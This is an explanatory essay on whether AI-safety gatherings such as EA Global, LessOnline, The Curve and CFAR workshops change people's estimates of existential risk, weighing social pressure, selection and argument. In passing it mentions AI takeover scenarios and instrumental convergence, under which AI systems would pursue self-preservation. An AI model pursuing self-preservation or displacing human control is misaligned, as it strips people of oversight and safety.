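# Do AI-safety conferences and communities change people's estimates of existential risk from AI?

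## The question and the gatherings it concerns

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, have compared these estimates for years. Far more people heard of them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

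People who attend AI-safety conferences, or who live among AI-safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, often give higher estimates of existential risk from AI than outsiders do. The gatherings may cause this, since attendees hear new arguments and spend days among people whose approval they may want. Or the gatherings may have no effect, and the people who choose to attend may already expect disaster. Outsiders need to know which explanation is right to decide how much to infer from the attendees' concern.

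### What the number measures

People who give a figure for p(doom) are often estimating different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Amodei's number is higher, but that doesn't show he is more worried, because one person could consistently hold both estimates.

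The most common source of confusion is what "doom" refers to. Some people mean only that everyone dies, while others include a takeover in which AI systems permanently displace humans from control but leave them alive. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the website LessWrong, had met people who gave a p(doom) of 45%, which seemed to him to roughly blend a 20% chance of extinction with a 50% chance of takeover. If he was right, a listener who takes "doom" to mean extinction would think these people put the risk of extinction at 45% rather than 20%.

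The period an estimate covers matters as much. Someone may think that today's language models will never reach human-level ability, but that whatever does reach it will be very hard to control. That person can give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030, as a commenter noted on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, published on the discussion forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The essay's author adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI ever kills humanity.

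Estimates also differ in whether they account for what humanity might do in the meantime. The LessWrong post distinguishes the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from the risk all things considered. Suppose someone puts the risk under present conditions at 60%, sees an even chance that governments or companies change course, and thinks a 10% risk would remain if they did. Her overall estimate is half of 60% plus half of 10%, or 35%. Either 60% or 35% would be an honest answer to "What's your p(doom)?"

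Anyone who measures a conference's effect can mistake a change in what attendees mean by existential risk for a change in their beliefs about it. An attendee who arrives thinking of extinction and leaves thinking of takeover will report a higher number, even if her beliefs about the world have not changed. Researchers can guard against this only by specifying the event, the date and the conditions in the survey question.

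### Where people meet

The largest of these gatherings are the effective altruism (EA) conferences. They cover several causes besides AI, though a closing session on the movement's relationship to AI safety drew more than 400 people at EA Global London in June 2025. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the main series, EA Global, is mostly for people who already know the movement's ideas well and act on them. Local organisers run the EAGx conferences, which have a regional focus and a broader audience. An EA Global ticket costs $500 by default, with reduced and free tickets for those who need them. IvanB's *Applications are now open for EA Global 2026!* lists conferences in San Francisco, London and the eastern United States, and a single approval admits a person to all of them.

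Everyone has to apply to attend EA Global. Organisers approved 84% of 3,460 applications in 2024, up from 68% of 1,414 in 2019, according to the forum post *EA Global admissions bar*. Attendees are still a selected group, because people who have never heard of effective altruism do not apply, and reviewers look for an understanding of its core ideas and a plan to act on them. Reviewers welcome applicants who disagree with the movement's consensus and can explain why, and they may turn away those who mainly want to learn or socialise.

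Organisers post many of the talks online, but people who attend can also use an app to look through each other's profiles and book one-to-one meetings. In the organisers' feedback surveys, attendees consistently rate these meetings among the most valuable parts of the event. The London conference had 1,596 attendees and, by the organisers' estimate in *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), probably more than 10,000 meetings. If each meeting was between two people, the average attendee had about a dozen private conversations over the weekend.

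Several smaller events take place at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley. *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes it as the default conference centre and clubhouse of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers, took place there for the third time in June 2026. It had no admissions committee, and tickets cost $550 early on and $675 later. The festival is nominally about writing, but AI dominates the conversation. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), a biologist guessed that 80% of attendees worked in software and that 80% of those worked on AI, which would mean nearly two thirds of all attendees worked on AI. He found the mood "pretty grim", and "what's your p(doom)?" was a common topic of conversation. A year later, in *LessOnline 2026*, nomagicpill (2026) wrote that a discussion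 of AI was never more than five feet away.

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley that met at Lighthaven in 2025, is more selective. People apply or are recommended, and the organisers choose whom to invite. An individual ticket in 2026 cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on the date. According to the event's own page, the Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve*, the organisers deliberately mix safety advocates with accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and with politicians, union leaders and journalists, all of whom expect AI to transform the world. The organisers encourage participants to skip sessions to talk to each other, and keep the venue open late so that they can. The writer Eli Pariser, who attended in October 2026, described a few hundred people who were chatty and warm on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath (Pariser 2026,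 *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*).

Residential workshops bring far fewer people together, but for longer. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) restarted its workshops in late 2025 after a pause of about five years. Around 25 participants and five instructors spend four and a half days together, most of them in one large house with shared bedrooms. Participants pay $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR (2026) scheduled another workshop in the Bay Area for the autumn. The classes teach techniques for thinking and planning, and AI risk is not on the syllabus. The workshops are relevant here because the organisers think the format works by giving people company in their thinking. They wrote in their announcement that "much of human thinking is social" and that people let themselves think in a certain way when they have companions who will think that way with them. A former employee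 replied to the announcement by warning people to stay away. He thought it risky to rework one's habits of mind in an isolated house where instructors have clearly higher status than participants, and he distrusted some of the staff, though he added that more than 95% of participants seemed unaffected by the problems he had seen.

Much of the contact happens outside any formal programme. Katja Grace, who leads research at the nonprofit AI Impacts, has hosted dinners in her Berkeley apartment where researchers and forecasters argue about AI until midnight. At such gatherings, a guest may open a conversation by asking for someone's p(doom). Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) reported on a picnic where employees of AI startups and large technology companies, activists and nonprofit researchers discussed how to prevent the collapse of civilisation.

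### Three routes to a higher estimate

Attendees could come to have higher estimates than outsiders through argument exposure, social pressure or selection.

Argument exposure means that a person revises her estimate because she hears reasons or facts she had not considered. At LessOnline 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo presented his work and took questions. He is a main author of a detailed scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027 and then kills everyone. A listener who had never followed such a scenario step by step might leave with good reason to raise or lower her estimate.

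Social pressure means that a person changes her stated or sincere estimate because she wants approval, status or belonging. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised this worry about people who move to the Bay Area, and some organisers share it. Ronny Fernandez co-ran the bootcamp that Transformer's article describes, a month-long programme for nearly 60 makers of short videos at Lighthaven in July 2026. He told Transformer that if the participants think the hosts are cool, "there's always going to be some incentive to agree". *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that many people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong to the group.

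Selection affects both who attends a gathering and who returns. Some people attend because they are already worried, and organisers pick others for qualities that tend to go with worry, such as the belief that AI will transform the world. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* disliked how people with high estimates dismiss those with low ones, and the reverse. If people with low estimates tire of this and stop coming, the average estimate among attendees rises even though no individual has changed their estimate.

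Exposure to arguments and social pressure can each change a person's estimate, while selection only affects who attends. Suppose a survey finds an average p(doom) of 20% among conference attendees and 5% among outsiders. The attendees may have averaged 5% before the conference, then raised their estimates because they heard good arguments or because they felt social pressure. Or they may have held 20% for years. The two averages alone can't show which of these happened.

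When an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observation alone cannot in general separate influence from the tendency of similar people to cluster, even with better statistics. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves this and gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. But they may instead have become friends through a shared love of roller-coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind it may have led each of them to jump.

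The proof also applies to estimates of AI risk. A temperament that inclines people to follow long speculative arguments to their end might lead a woman both to settle in Berkeley and to conclude that AI is dangerous. If her friends there share that temperament, their estimates last year will help predict hers this year, even if they never influenced her. Adjusting for her own earlier estimate does not remove the problem, as Shalizi and Thomas show. A researcher needs to measure the temperament, make strong assumptions about it, or run an experiment that randomly selects who attends.

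The Lighthaven bootcamp shows how hard it is to separate possible causes in a real case. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone to make videos against taking the risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the participants' videos and never saw one. The participants had met AI-safety experts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to the rationalist community and who expects AI to kill everyone. They were living rent-free with hosts they admired, and those hosts had chosen nearly all of them. A few already cared about the risk when they applied. Any of these facts could explain why the reporter saw no such videos.

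Events in the wider world can also change the estimates of attendees and non-attendees alike. nomagicpill reported that LessOnline 2026 persuaded many attendees that AI with general human-level ability was close, through conversations and an "osmosis of ideas and general sentiments". But he added that AI's steady progress since the previous year's festival had helped persuade them. People who stayed at home saw that progress too, so a researcher has to compare attendees with similar people who did not attend, over the same months, to tell how much a festival changed attendees' views.

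### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

A person can also hold two estimates at once. Her independent impression is the estimate she reaches from the arguments alone. Her all-things-considered estimate also accounts for what other people believe and the chance that the arguments contain errors. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a 2008 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky proposed the name "independent impression".

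Suppose Maya reads the main arguments and estimates the risk at 5%. At a conference, a dozen researchers she respects tell her their estimates are about 30%, but none gives her a reason she has not already weighed. Her independent impression is still 5%, because she still thinks the arguments support that figure. Her all-things-considered estimate rises to 12%, because she thinks the researchers may have noticed something she missed. If one of them then points out a mistake in her reasoning, her independent impression may change as well. If she tells people at dinner that her estimate is 30%, because saying 5% earns her odd looks, she has changed what she says without changing either estimate.

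Maya's move to 12% is deference. She moved because she wants to be right, not because she wants approval, though the two motives look the same from the outside. A survey that asks only for p(doom) will not show whether people gave their own impression or an estimate based on deference to others, and they may not always know themselves. In 2009, two members of the rationalist community recommended that everyone keep these two kinds of belief apart. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the line between them is blurred, because most of what anyone "knows" depends indirectly on other people's word.

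The ways a gathering changes minds can lower an estimate as well as raise it. At The Curve in 2025, Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listened to a well-known researcher explain his approach to building safe superintelligence. She wrote in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) that she was surprised and glad to hear he had grown more optimistic about it over the past couple of years. She did not report a change in her own p(doom), but such news is a reason to lower an estimate. Wanting approval can also lower people's estimates when they are among accelerationists.

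Some attendees don't adopt the prevailing view. The biologist at LessOnline 2025 agreed that superintelligent AI was likely within a decade, but he still gave about a one-in-three chance that the AI boom would stall before then, and he went home convinced that research with a twenty-year payoff was worth doing. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, noticed at The Curve that the most worried and the most hopeful attendees often started from the same facts but differed in their sense of "pace, control, and trust". When people disagree for those reasons, exchanging facts may not change their estimates.

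## The view that community life inflates estimates of risk

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay on the EA Forum explaining why very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. His own estimates were around 10% for doom and around 40% for the chance that people could build advanced, power-seeking AI by 2070. At an EA social event he had met someone who gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070 and who had poor calibration, meaning that this person's stated probabilities did not match how often the predicted events happened.

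Sempere noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their estimates, and he took this as a sign of social influence. The suspicion is reasonable, because most of the arguments are online, and people who move gain new friends, colleagues and perhaps an employer as well as some new arguments. But Sempere did not say how many people he had in mind or give their estimates from before and after they moved. People who are already growing more worried also have a reason to move there, so their estimates might have risen wherever they lived.

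Sempere acknowledged the essay's weaknesses. He warned that putting unease into words can turn into rationalising it, and said he was largely reacting to his own "imperfectly digested understanding" of ideas he had met between 2016 and 2019. The ideas came from the circle around LessWrong, CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. He allowed that perhaps nobody still held them in that form.

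### High estimates as a mark of good reasoning

Sempere suspects that leaders in the Bay Area treat belief in high risk, and in the early arrival of powerful AI, as what a rational person concludes. In a community that prizes rationality, members who remain unconvinced then seem irrational. This gives them a strong incentive to let themselves be persuaded and to look for more arguments supporting those beliefs.

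Sempere's example concerns a method that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used to estimate the risk. Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities. This method tends to produce low totals, since even six steps at 70% each come to only about 12%. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that it is biased towards low answers. Sempere wanted to give some weight to that criticism and some to the possibility that catastrophe does require several separate things to go wrong. He felt that people around him expected him to drop that possibility because Soares had already dealt with it in a blog post.

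Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied at length under the essay. He thought Soares's arguments were good, but not so conclusive that no reasonable person could disagree. Bensinger wrote that if Sempere's friends were treating the matter as closed, Sempere deserved credit for resisting them. He also thought that some social distortion occurred in the community, though less than the wider culture produces in the opposite direction.

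Bensinger described more complicated incentives than Sempere did. By 2023 the leaders and main funders of effective altruism were very worried about AI, so members could gain money and standing by appearing worried too. But he thought the most comfortable position was a medium estimate, high enough to take the risk seriously but lower than MIRI's. Some groups of friends would also think a person foolish for taking AI risk seriously at all, while others would think the same of anyone whose p(doom) was below 90%. If Bensinger is right, social pressure pulls a newcomer towards what her friends believe. It would raise an initial estimate of 2% if her friends were more worried, and lower one of 90% if they were moderates. Experiments on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded groups to move further in the direction they already lean, suggest that a group's average can shift as well.

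A commenter connected with 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, described a different incentive, which affects what people say more than what they believe. The commenter's estimate was near 5%, partly because they deferred to worried experts "at a discount". If many outsiders do this, Bay Area residents who want to influence them have a reason to exaggerate. For example, if outsiders halve every figure they hear, a researcher who wants them to believe 30% has to say 60%. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but had not seen anyone act on it.

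### Separation from ordinary surroundings

Sempere argues that people become more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true, when they spend a long time away from their normal lives. Someone who hears at a residential camp that AI may kill everyone might have nobody to ask except people who already believe it, whereas at home they could mention it to friends who find it odd.

Sempere drew on his own experience of ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organised until 2019. He wrote that he was "a bit freaked out" by how far the camp had isolated people from their normal lives. He thought some people he met around CFAR were willing to go to great lengths to convince others that AI was important. An ESPR instructor told him that the camp had since separated from CFAR and been trying to reduce these problems. Sempere called what he learned from the experience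 a personal update and did not necessarily expect it to apply elsewhere.

He also quoted a Facebook comment by a co-founder of CFAR who had left the organisation. The co-founder wrote that CFAR had "always fetishized the end of the world". Its staff wanted above all to run workshops that impressed people, the co-founder said, but they also had a usually hidden aim of making participants afraid of AI risk in a particular way and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. According to the co-founder, staff gathered data on whether the workshops helped anyone, but the answers never affected CFAR's strategy. Staff also arranged the lectures so that participants would be less inclined to notice what was happening and object. The co-founder thought CFAR had become more honest in 2016, when it said openly that it was working on existential risk.

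This insider testimony deserves weight as evidence of what some staff intended. It is much weaker evidence about the participants, since neither the co-founder nor Sempere gives anyone's estimate before and after a workshop or camp. Bensinger attended CFAR workshops in 2013 and 2018, and neither struck him as dishonest or as an attempt to wow him. But he had heard conflicting stories about the early years, and he found the co-founder's account a realistic description of how such a project could go wrong.

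The dispute continued when CFAR announced its new workshops in 2025. The former employee who warned people to stay away wrote that some staff had agendas that they often did not disclose and that could come before participants' interests. Anna Salamon, who led the relaunch, denied failing in her duties to participants and said she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI-safety work. But in the announcement she wrote that too much of her earlier work for CFAR, and of her recruiting for MIRI, had gone into getting large numbers of people to "sync up", and that fear and urgency had made matters harder. Telling participants about the recruiting would have made it more honest, but it might have been just as persuasive.

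Salamon also guessed that the workshops had done the most good for people who passed through briefly and kept other influences in their lives. People who settle in the Bay Area may find those influences hard to keep. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) says it would be hard to find an AI-safety researcher in the area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Many also depend on the same funders. The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. A visitor who had spent up to six weeks at a time in the Bay Area estimated that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the visitor's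 own office, and at any moment more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. The visitor had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

The separation can begin long before anyone moves. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online forums, and then chooses a career based on what she reads there. By the time she is building language models at a technology company, the community has shaped most of her major decisions, so doubting its central claim would mean doubting much of her own life.

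### What people in Berkeley would not say

In February 2023 another visitor went to Berkeley to ask people what they found hard to say or to think about clearly. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The visitor then wrote short, anonymous stories based on the experiences of around ten of these people, who checked the stories.

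Several of the stories fit Sempere's account. A young researcher avoided asking basic questions because he feared others would think him stupid and ignore him. Another man found it hard to consider whether effective altruism was doing harm. He expected his friends and colleagues, most of whom belonged to the movement, to drift away if he left. A former local group organiser remembered discussion templates with the conclusions already filled in. He had steered conversations towards those conclusions and subtly pressured members to accept views he did not fully understand. By the time the stories appeared some months later, the organiser no longer stood by his account, and the researcher stood by his less firmly.

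But other people kept their alarm to themselves. One man suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might end civilisation, but said nothing because it would have been unbearably awkward. Another hid his doubts about a large investment in Anthropic from his friends who worked there, partly because he might want a job at the company himself. A third kept avoiding scenarios with a very high p(doom) because he found them oppressive to imagine. A graduate who had come for an AI-safety programme felt that he had finally found people who took the end of the world as seriously as he already did.

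The visitor's method made social pressure easy to find. One prepared question was which topics were hard to think about "due to social pressures". The visitor chose some of the stories because they were surprising, and filled gaps with interpretation that the interviewees may have been too ready to accept. Nobody in the stories reports a p(doom) from both before and after arriving in Berkeley. They do describe a good deal of silence, which could affect estimates indirectly. A newcomer who never hears her colleagues' doubts may conclude that they have none, and defer to a consensus that is weaker than it looks.

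### Objections answered one at a time

Sempere had heard enthusiastic believers in AI risk say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their case, and that they could persuade each one, but only by talking to them individually. Sempere thought this showed how a community can win every argument without facing the whole case against it. Each newcomer brings one or two objections and meets people who have prepared answers to all of them. Believers may instead take the pattern as a sign that the objections are weak.

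Suppose, for illustration, that ten newcomers each raise a different objection, any one of which would defeat the case for high risk if it were sound. After hearing the community's answer, each newcomer reasonably gives their own objection only a 10% chance of being sound. If the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is about 65%. A person who heard all ten exchanges should therefore be much less convinced that the risk is high than any of the newcomers. The gap would be smaller in practice, because real objections overlap and few would defeat the whole case.

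*Motivation gaps*, a 2024 LessWrong essay by a critic of effective altruism, illustrates this process with an invented school-leaver called Emily. She reads convincing articles about AI risk and finds a local group full of clever, committed people. When she searches for rebuttals, she finds insults and articles that dismiss the idea without giving reasons. She takes the best objections back to the group, but its members already have polished replies by professional researchers. She concludes that the risk is high and starts a career in AI policy.

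Emily has tried to be fair, and her conclusion may be correct. In a discussion Sempere quotes, a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, pointed out that defenders of evolution also keep prepared answers to creationists' objections. A creationist who raises a single objection will lose the argument to someone with a prepared answer, and should. Emily's mistake is to judge how strong the opposing case could be by the quality of the opposition she found.

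### Sceptics who leave

On this view, the case against AI risk is weak because the people who might have strengthened it worked on other things. Someone who hears the argument for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million is unlikely to spend years refuting it. In the discussion that Sempere quotes, a member of Samotsvety compared this with Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded reader may find the defenders' arguments stronger whether or not Christianity is true. The discussion also included the example of Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, which reassured doubting Dominican priests. The person who raised it had needed some time to understand the proofs, and more time to see why they fail.

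The people who leave may know things that those who stay do not. The discussion's examples are neuroscientists who thought that larger neural networks would never reach the relevant abilities, engineers who saw plodding progress, and policy specialists who expected AI to be safe by default. They would probably give poor reasons if pressed on the spot, but after years of work on their reasons they might do as well as the other side, or discover that they were wrong. AI's progress since 2023 is evidence against the neuroscientists' and engineers' views, though it does not settle whether AI is safe by default.

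Bensinger thought Sempere was overstating this problem. He wrote that people had put plenty of effort into arguing against AI risk, although much of it was shallow, like the effort people put into winning an argument at the office. He added that effective altruists and rationalists look harder for flaws in their own arguments than apologists do. His main point was that the debate was old, so even if people put ten times as much work into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter far less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth.

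This reply assumes that the subject had stayed the same, but it had changed. Sempere noted that MIRI's early work imagined AI systems quite unlike those that deep learning later produced, and he was unsure which of the old concerns still applied. Bensinger believed deep learning had made matters worse, because it gives engineers so little insight into the systems they build. Whichever of them is right, deep learning raised new questions, and by 2023 people had spent much less time on those than on the old ones.

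Sempere answered that MIRI employed Bensinger in research communications, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that he was wrong. Bensinger replied that he had published a long list of reasons to worry less. Another commenter thought that one such post counted for little beside everything MIRI had written on the other side. Bensinger thought this was unfair, since people who believe the risk is extreme will naturally write more about the reasons for it. He added that MIRI's founders had set out to build powerful AI as fast as possible before they came to believe this, and that they lost their first big donor, Peter Thiel, after he came to find them too gloomy.

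That history is a good answer to the charge that MIRI's staff believe what they are paid to believe. But Sempere's complaint was that if only one side has a reason to keep arguing, the collection of arguments will be lopsided even if everyone argues honestly. He didn't think anyone was hiding arguments, just as a conspiracy doesn't explain why the Middle Ages produced so many proofs of God.

Funding was also lopsided. *Motivation gaps* estimated AI safety funding at about half a billion dollars and the number of organisations devoted to scepticism at roughly zero. A commenter objected that AI companies have an immense financial interest in keeping fears of extinction from gaining political influence. The author expected companies to fund sceptics once regulation threatened profits, but did not think this had happened by 2024.

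Some funding has also gone to sceptical arguments. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totalling $225,000. The winning entries were more sceptical than the funder, but a staff member said they had not moved the judges' views "a ton". This may be because the arguments were weak or because the judges were hard to persuade. A prize rewards a few writers for finished work, while a salary lets someone work on an argument for years. *Motivation gaps* was written by a critic who had published numerous sceptical articles and earned nothing from them.

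A few dissenters stay in the community and argue against AI risk anyway. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Barnett explains why he is more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and says he spends a significant amount of his time pushing back against arguments for AI risk. People like him reduce the imbalance between the two sides. The imbalance also doesn't show which side is right. The people who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than those who were unconcerned, as *Motivation gaps* acknowledges, and they were correct.

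### The appeal of cosmic significance

Belief in AI risk can also be attractive because it makes a person's work seem important. A mathematician and computer scientist who had once considered a career in AI safety described this appeal on the EA Forum. The writer already expected their skills to bring wealth, fun, respect and power, and the only other thing they wanted was cosmic significance. AI safety offered that, because one person's work might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness. The writer called this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning". In a community, people with the same skills and the same desire could reinforce each other's belief.

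The same writer also blamed words such as "self-driving" for making ordinary software seem to have intentions, and the custom of stating probabilities as percentages for making very small numbers feel absurd. A commenter under Sempere's essay made a similar point, saying that the popular estimate of 5% seemed to mean "can't rule it out", and wondered why hardly anyone who felt that way said 0.1%.

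The writer's confession explains one person's former confidence, and the writer may have overcorrected. The writer came to see a good case for putting the chance that AI-safety work is effective below one in 10<sup>50</sup>, which takes far more certainty than the 96% that alarmed Sempere. Wanting to matter is also no sign that a danger is unreal, since a doctor may enjoy being needed during a real epidemic. Other people are inclined to avoid believing in the danger, like the man in Berkeley who kept flinching away from thoughts of doom.

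### How far to discount a community's estimate

All these mechanisms would work equally well if the danger were real. Leaders can make a true belief a test of good sense, and a camp can isolate teenagers while teaching them something correct. Prepared answers, departing sceptics and a longing for significance can also accompany a true belief. If newcomers to Berkeley would raise their estimates just as often whether AI is safe or dangerous, the rise gives an outsider no reason to raise or lower her own estimate.

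Bensinger warned that such suspicion can become a trap. If people with a high p(doom) mostly give arguments for doom, a suspicious listener decides they are leaving out the arguments for hope. If they give both kinds equally, he decides they can't really believe their own number. Sempere replied that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, while weak or fuzzy arguments would count for much less. He could also watch AI's progress himself, check whose views predicted it best, and rely on a few people he trusted for independent reasons. But he conceded in the essay that he might have made it impossible for other people's arguments about AI to persuade him.

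## The view that community life corrects estimates that were too low

Bensinger thinks the wider culture distorts beliefs about AI more than the community does, and in the opposite direction. If he is right, someone who arrives at a conference with a p(doom) of 1% may hold that estimate partly because their colleagues would laugh at a higher one. If they leave with 10%, the conference may have freed them from that social pressure, and the new estimate may be more accurate.

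The idea of AI systems overthrowing humanity sounded very weird to Bensinger. He thought anyone would find it hard to take seriously emotionally, because the danger is new, it resembles science fiction, and people are tempted to imagine the AI as a kind of human, though it may not think like one. He felt better able to weigh the arguments on both sides after he had spent a long time with the idea, worked through concrete scenarios and found peers to discuss it with. He added that he was describing only his own experience. If Sempere felt pressed to accept the risk, Bensinger was willing to assume that Sempere was right about what he had experienced.

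On this view, estimates rise after a gathering because people have learned something, and the long immersion that troubled Sempere is how people learn difficult things. A physics student who spends years among people who already accept quantum mechanics ends up believing things that sound absurd to her family, and few people would attribute that to social pressure. But she can test the theory in a laboratory. Nobody can safely test whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so a newcomer to Berkeley has to rely much more on the judgement of the people around him.

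### Why outsiders may start too low

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was slow to take the danger seriously. According to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust intellectually and emotionally. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio admits that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. For most of his career, his results had seemed far from human abilities. He suggests that psychology may help explain why leading researchers who are generally rational and share humanist values disagree so strongly about existential risk.

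Bengio's account supports Bensinger's claim that the risk takes time to absorb. It gives less support to the idea that people need a community to absorb it, because Bengio lives in Montreal and began to change his mind in response to a chatbot that anyone could use.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, by contrast, met the community early and left unconvinced. He attended EA Global in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and hen welfare, but most of his conversations were about AI. Afterwards he published an article about his fear that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the good it could do. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to take the technology so lightly.

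Matthews blames his mistake on his assumption that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it, and on his bias against anything that resembled futurism, which struck him as vaguely frivolous. He thinks much of academia shares this bias. His account fits Bensinger's description of the outside culture well. It also shows that a person can spend a conference among worried people and come away no more worried.

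AI researchers face a similar pressure within their own profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey in which 671 researchers were asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who tells such colleagues that she is worried may seem not to understand her own field. The majority may be right about most of the concerns they hear.

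The outside culture may not push estimates down as much as Bensinger thinks. A commenter under Matthews's essay pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines long before most people heard of AI safety. Bensinger could answer that these films make the danger sound like fiction. But it is often sensible to dismiss predictions that sound like fiction, because most of them are wrong, though someone who dismisses them all will occasionally miss something enormous. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier futurist movement, as a case in which this kind of speculation went badly wrong.

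### Whether informed people worry more

In the discussion that Sempere quoted, a member of Samotsvety proposed testing a position by whether people who know more about the subject tend to end up on one side, which they considered a better test than whether its defenders win arguments. Several surveys are relevant to this test.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people and estimated a response rate of 10%. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge AI-safety fellowship that supported his research. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

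Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

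People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for some narrower beliefs. Among respondents who knew the idea of scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no association (0.09) with the view that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 77% of the sample held that view, including many who did not know the terms.

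Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His correlations do not establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers probably also account for part of the pattern. They knew the concepts best, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. Because they had chosen to work on the problem, their answers cannot show that reading about it makes a typical researcher more worried.

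Respondents who were more familiar with other subjects tended to be less concerned. Those who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to agree that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between safety knowledge and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning.

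Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about learning because respondents were randomly assigned what to read. Each read one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again afterwards, their answers had moved slightly towards concern, but the passages had no significant effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Bensinger's view also gives little reason to expect a large effect from under five minutes of reading, since he thinks people need time and company.

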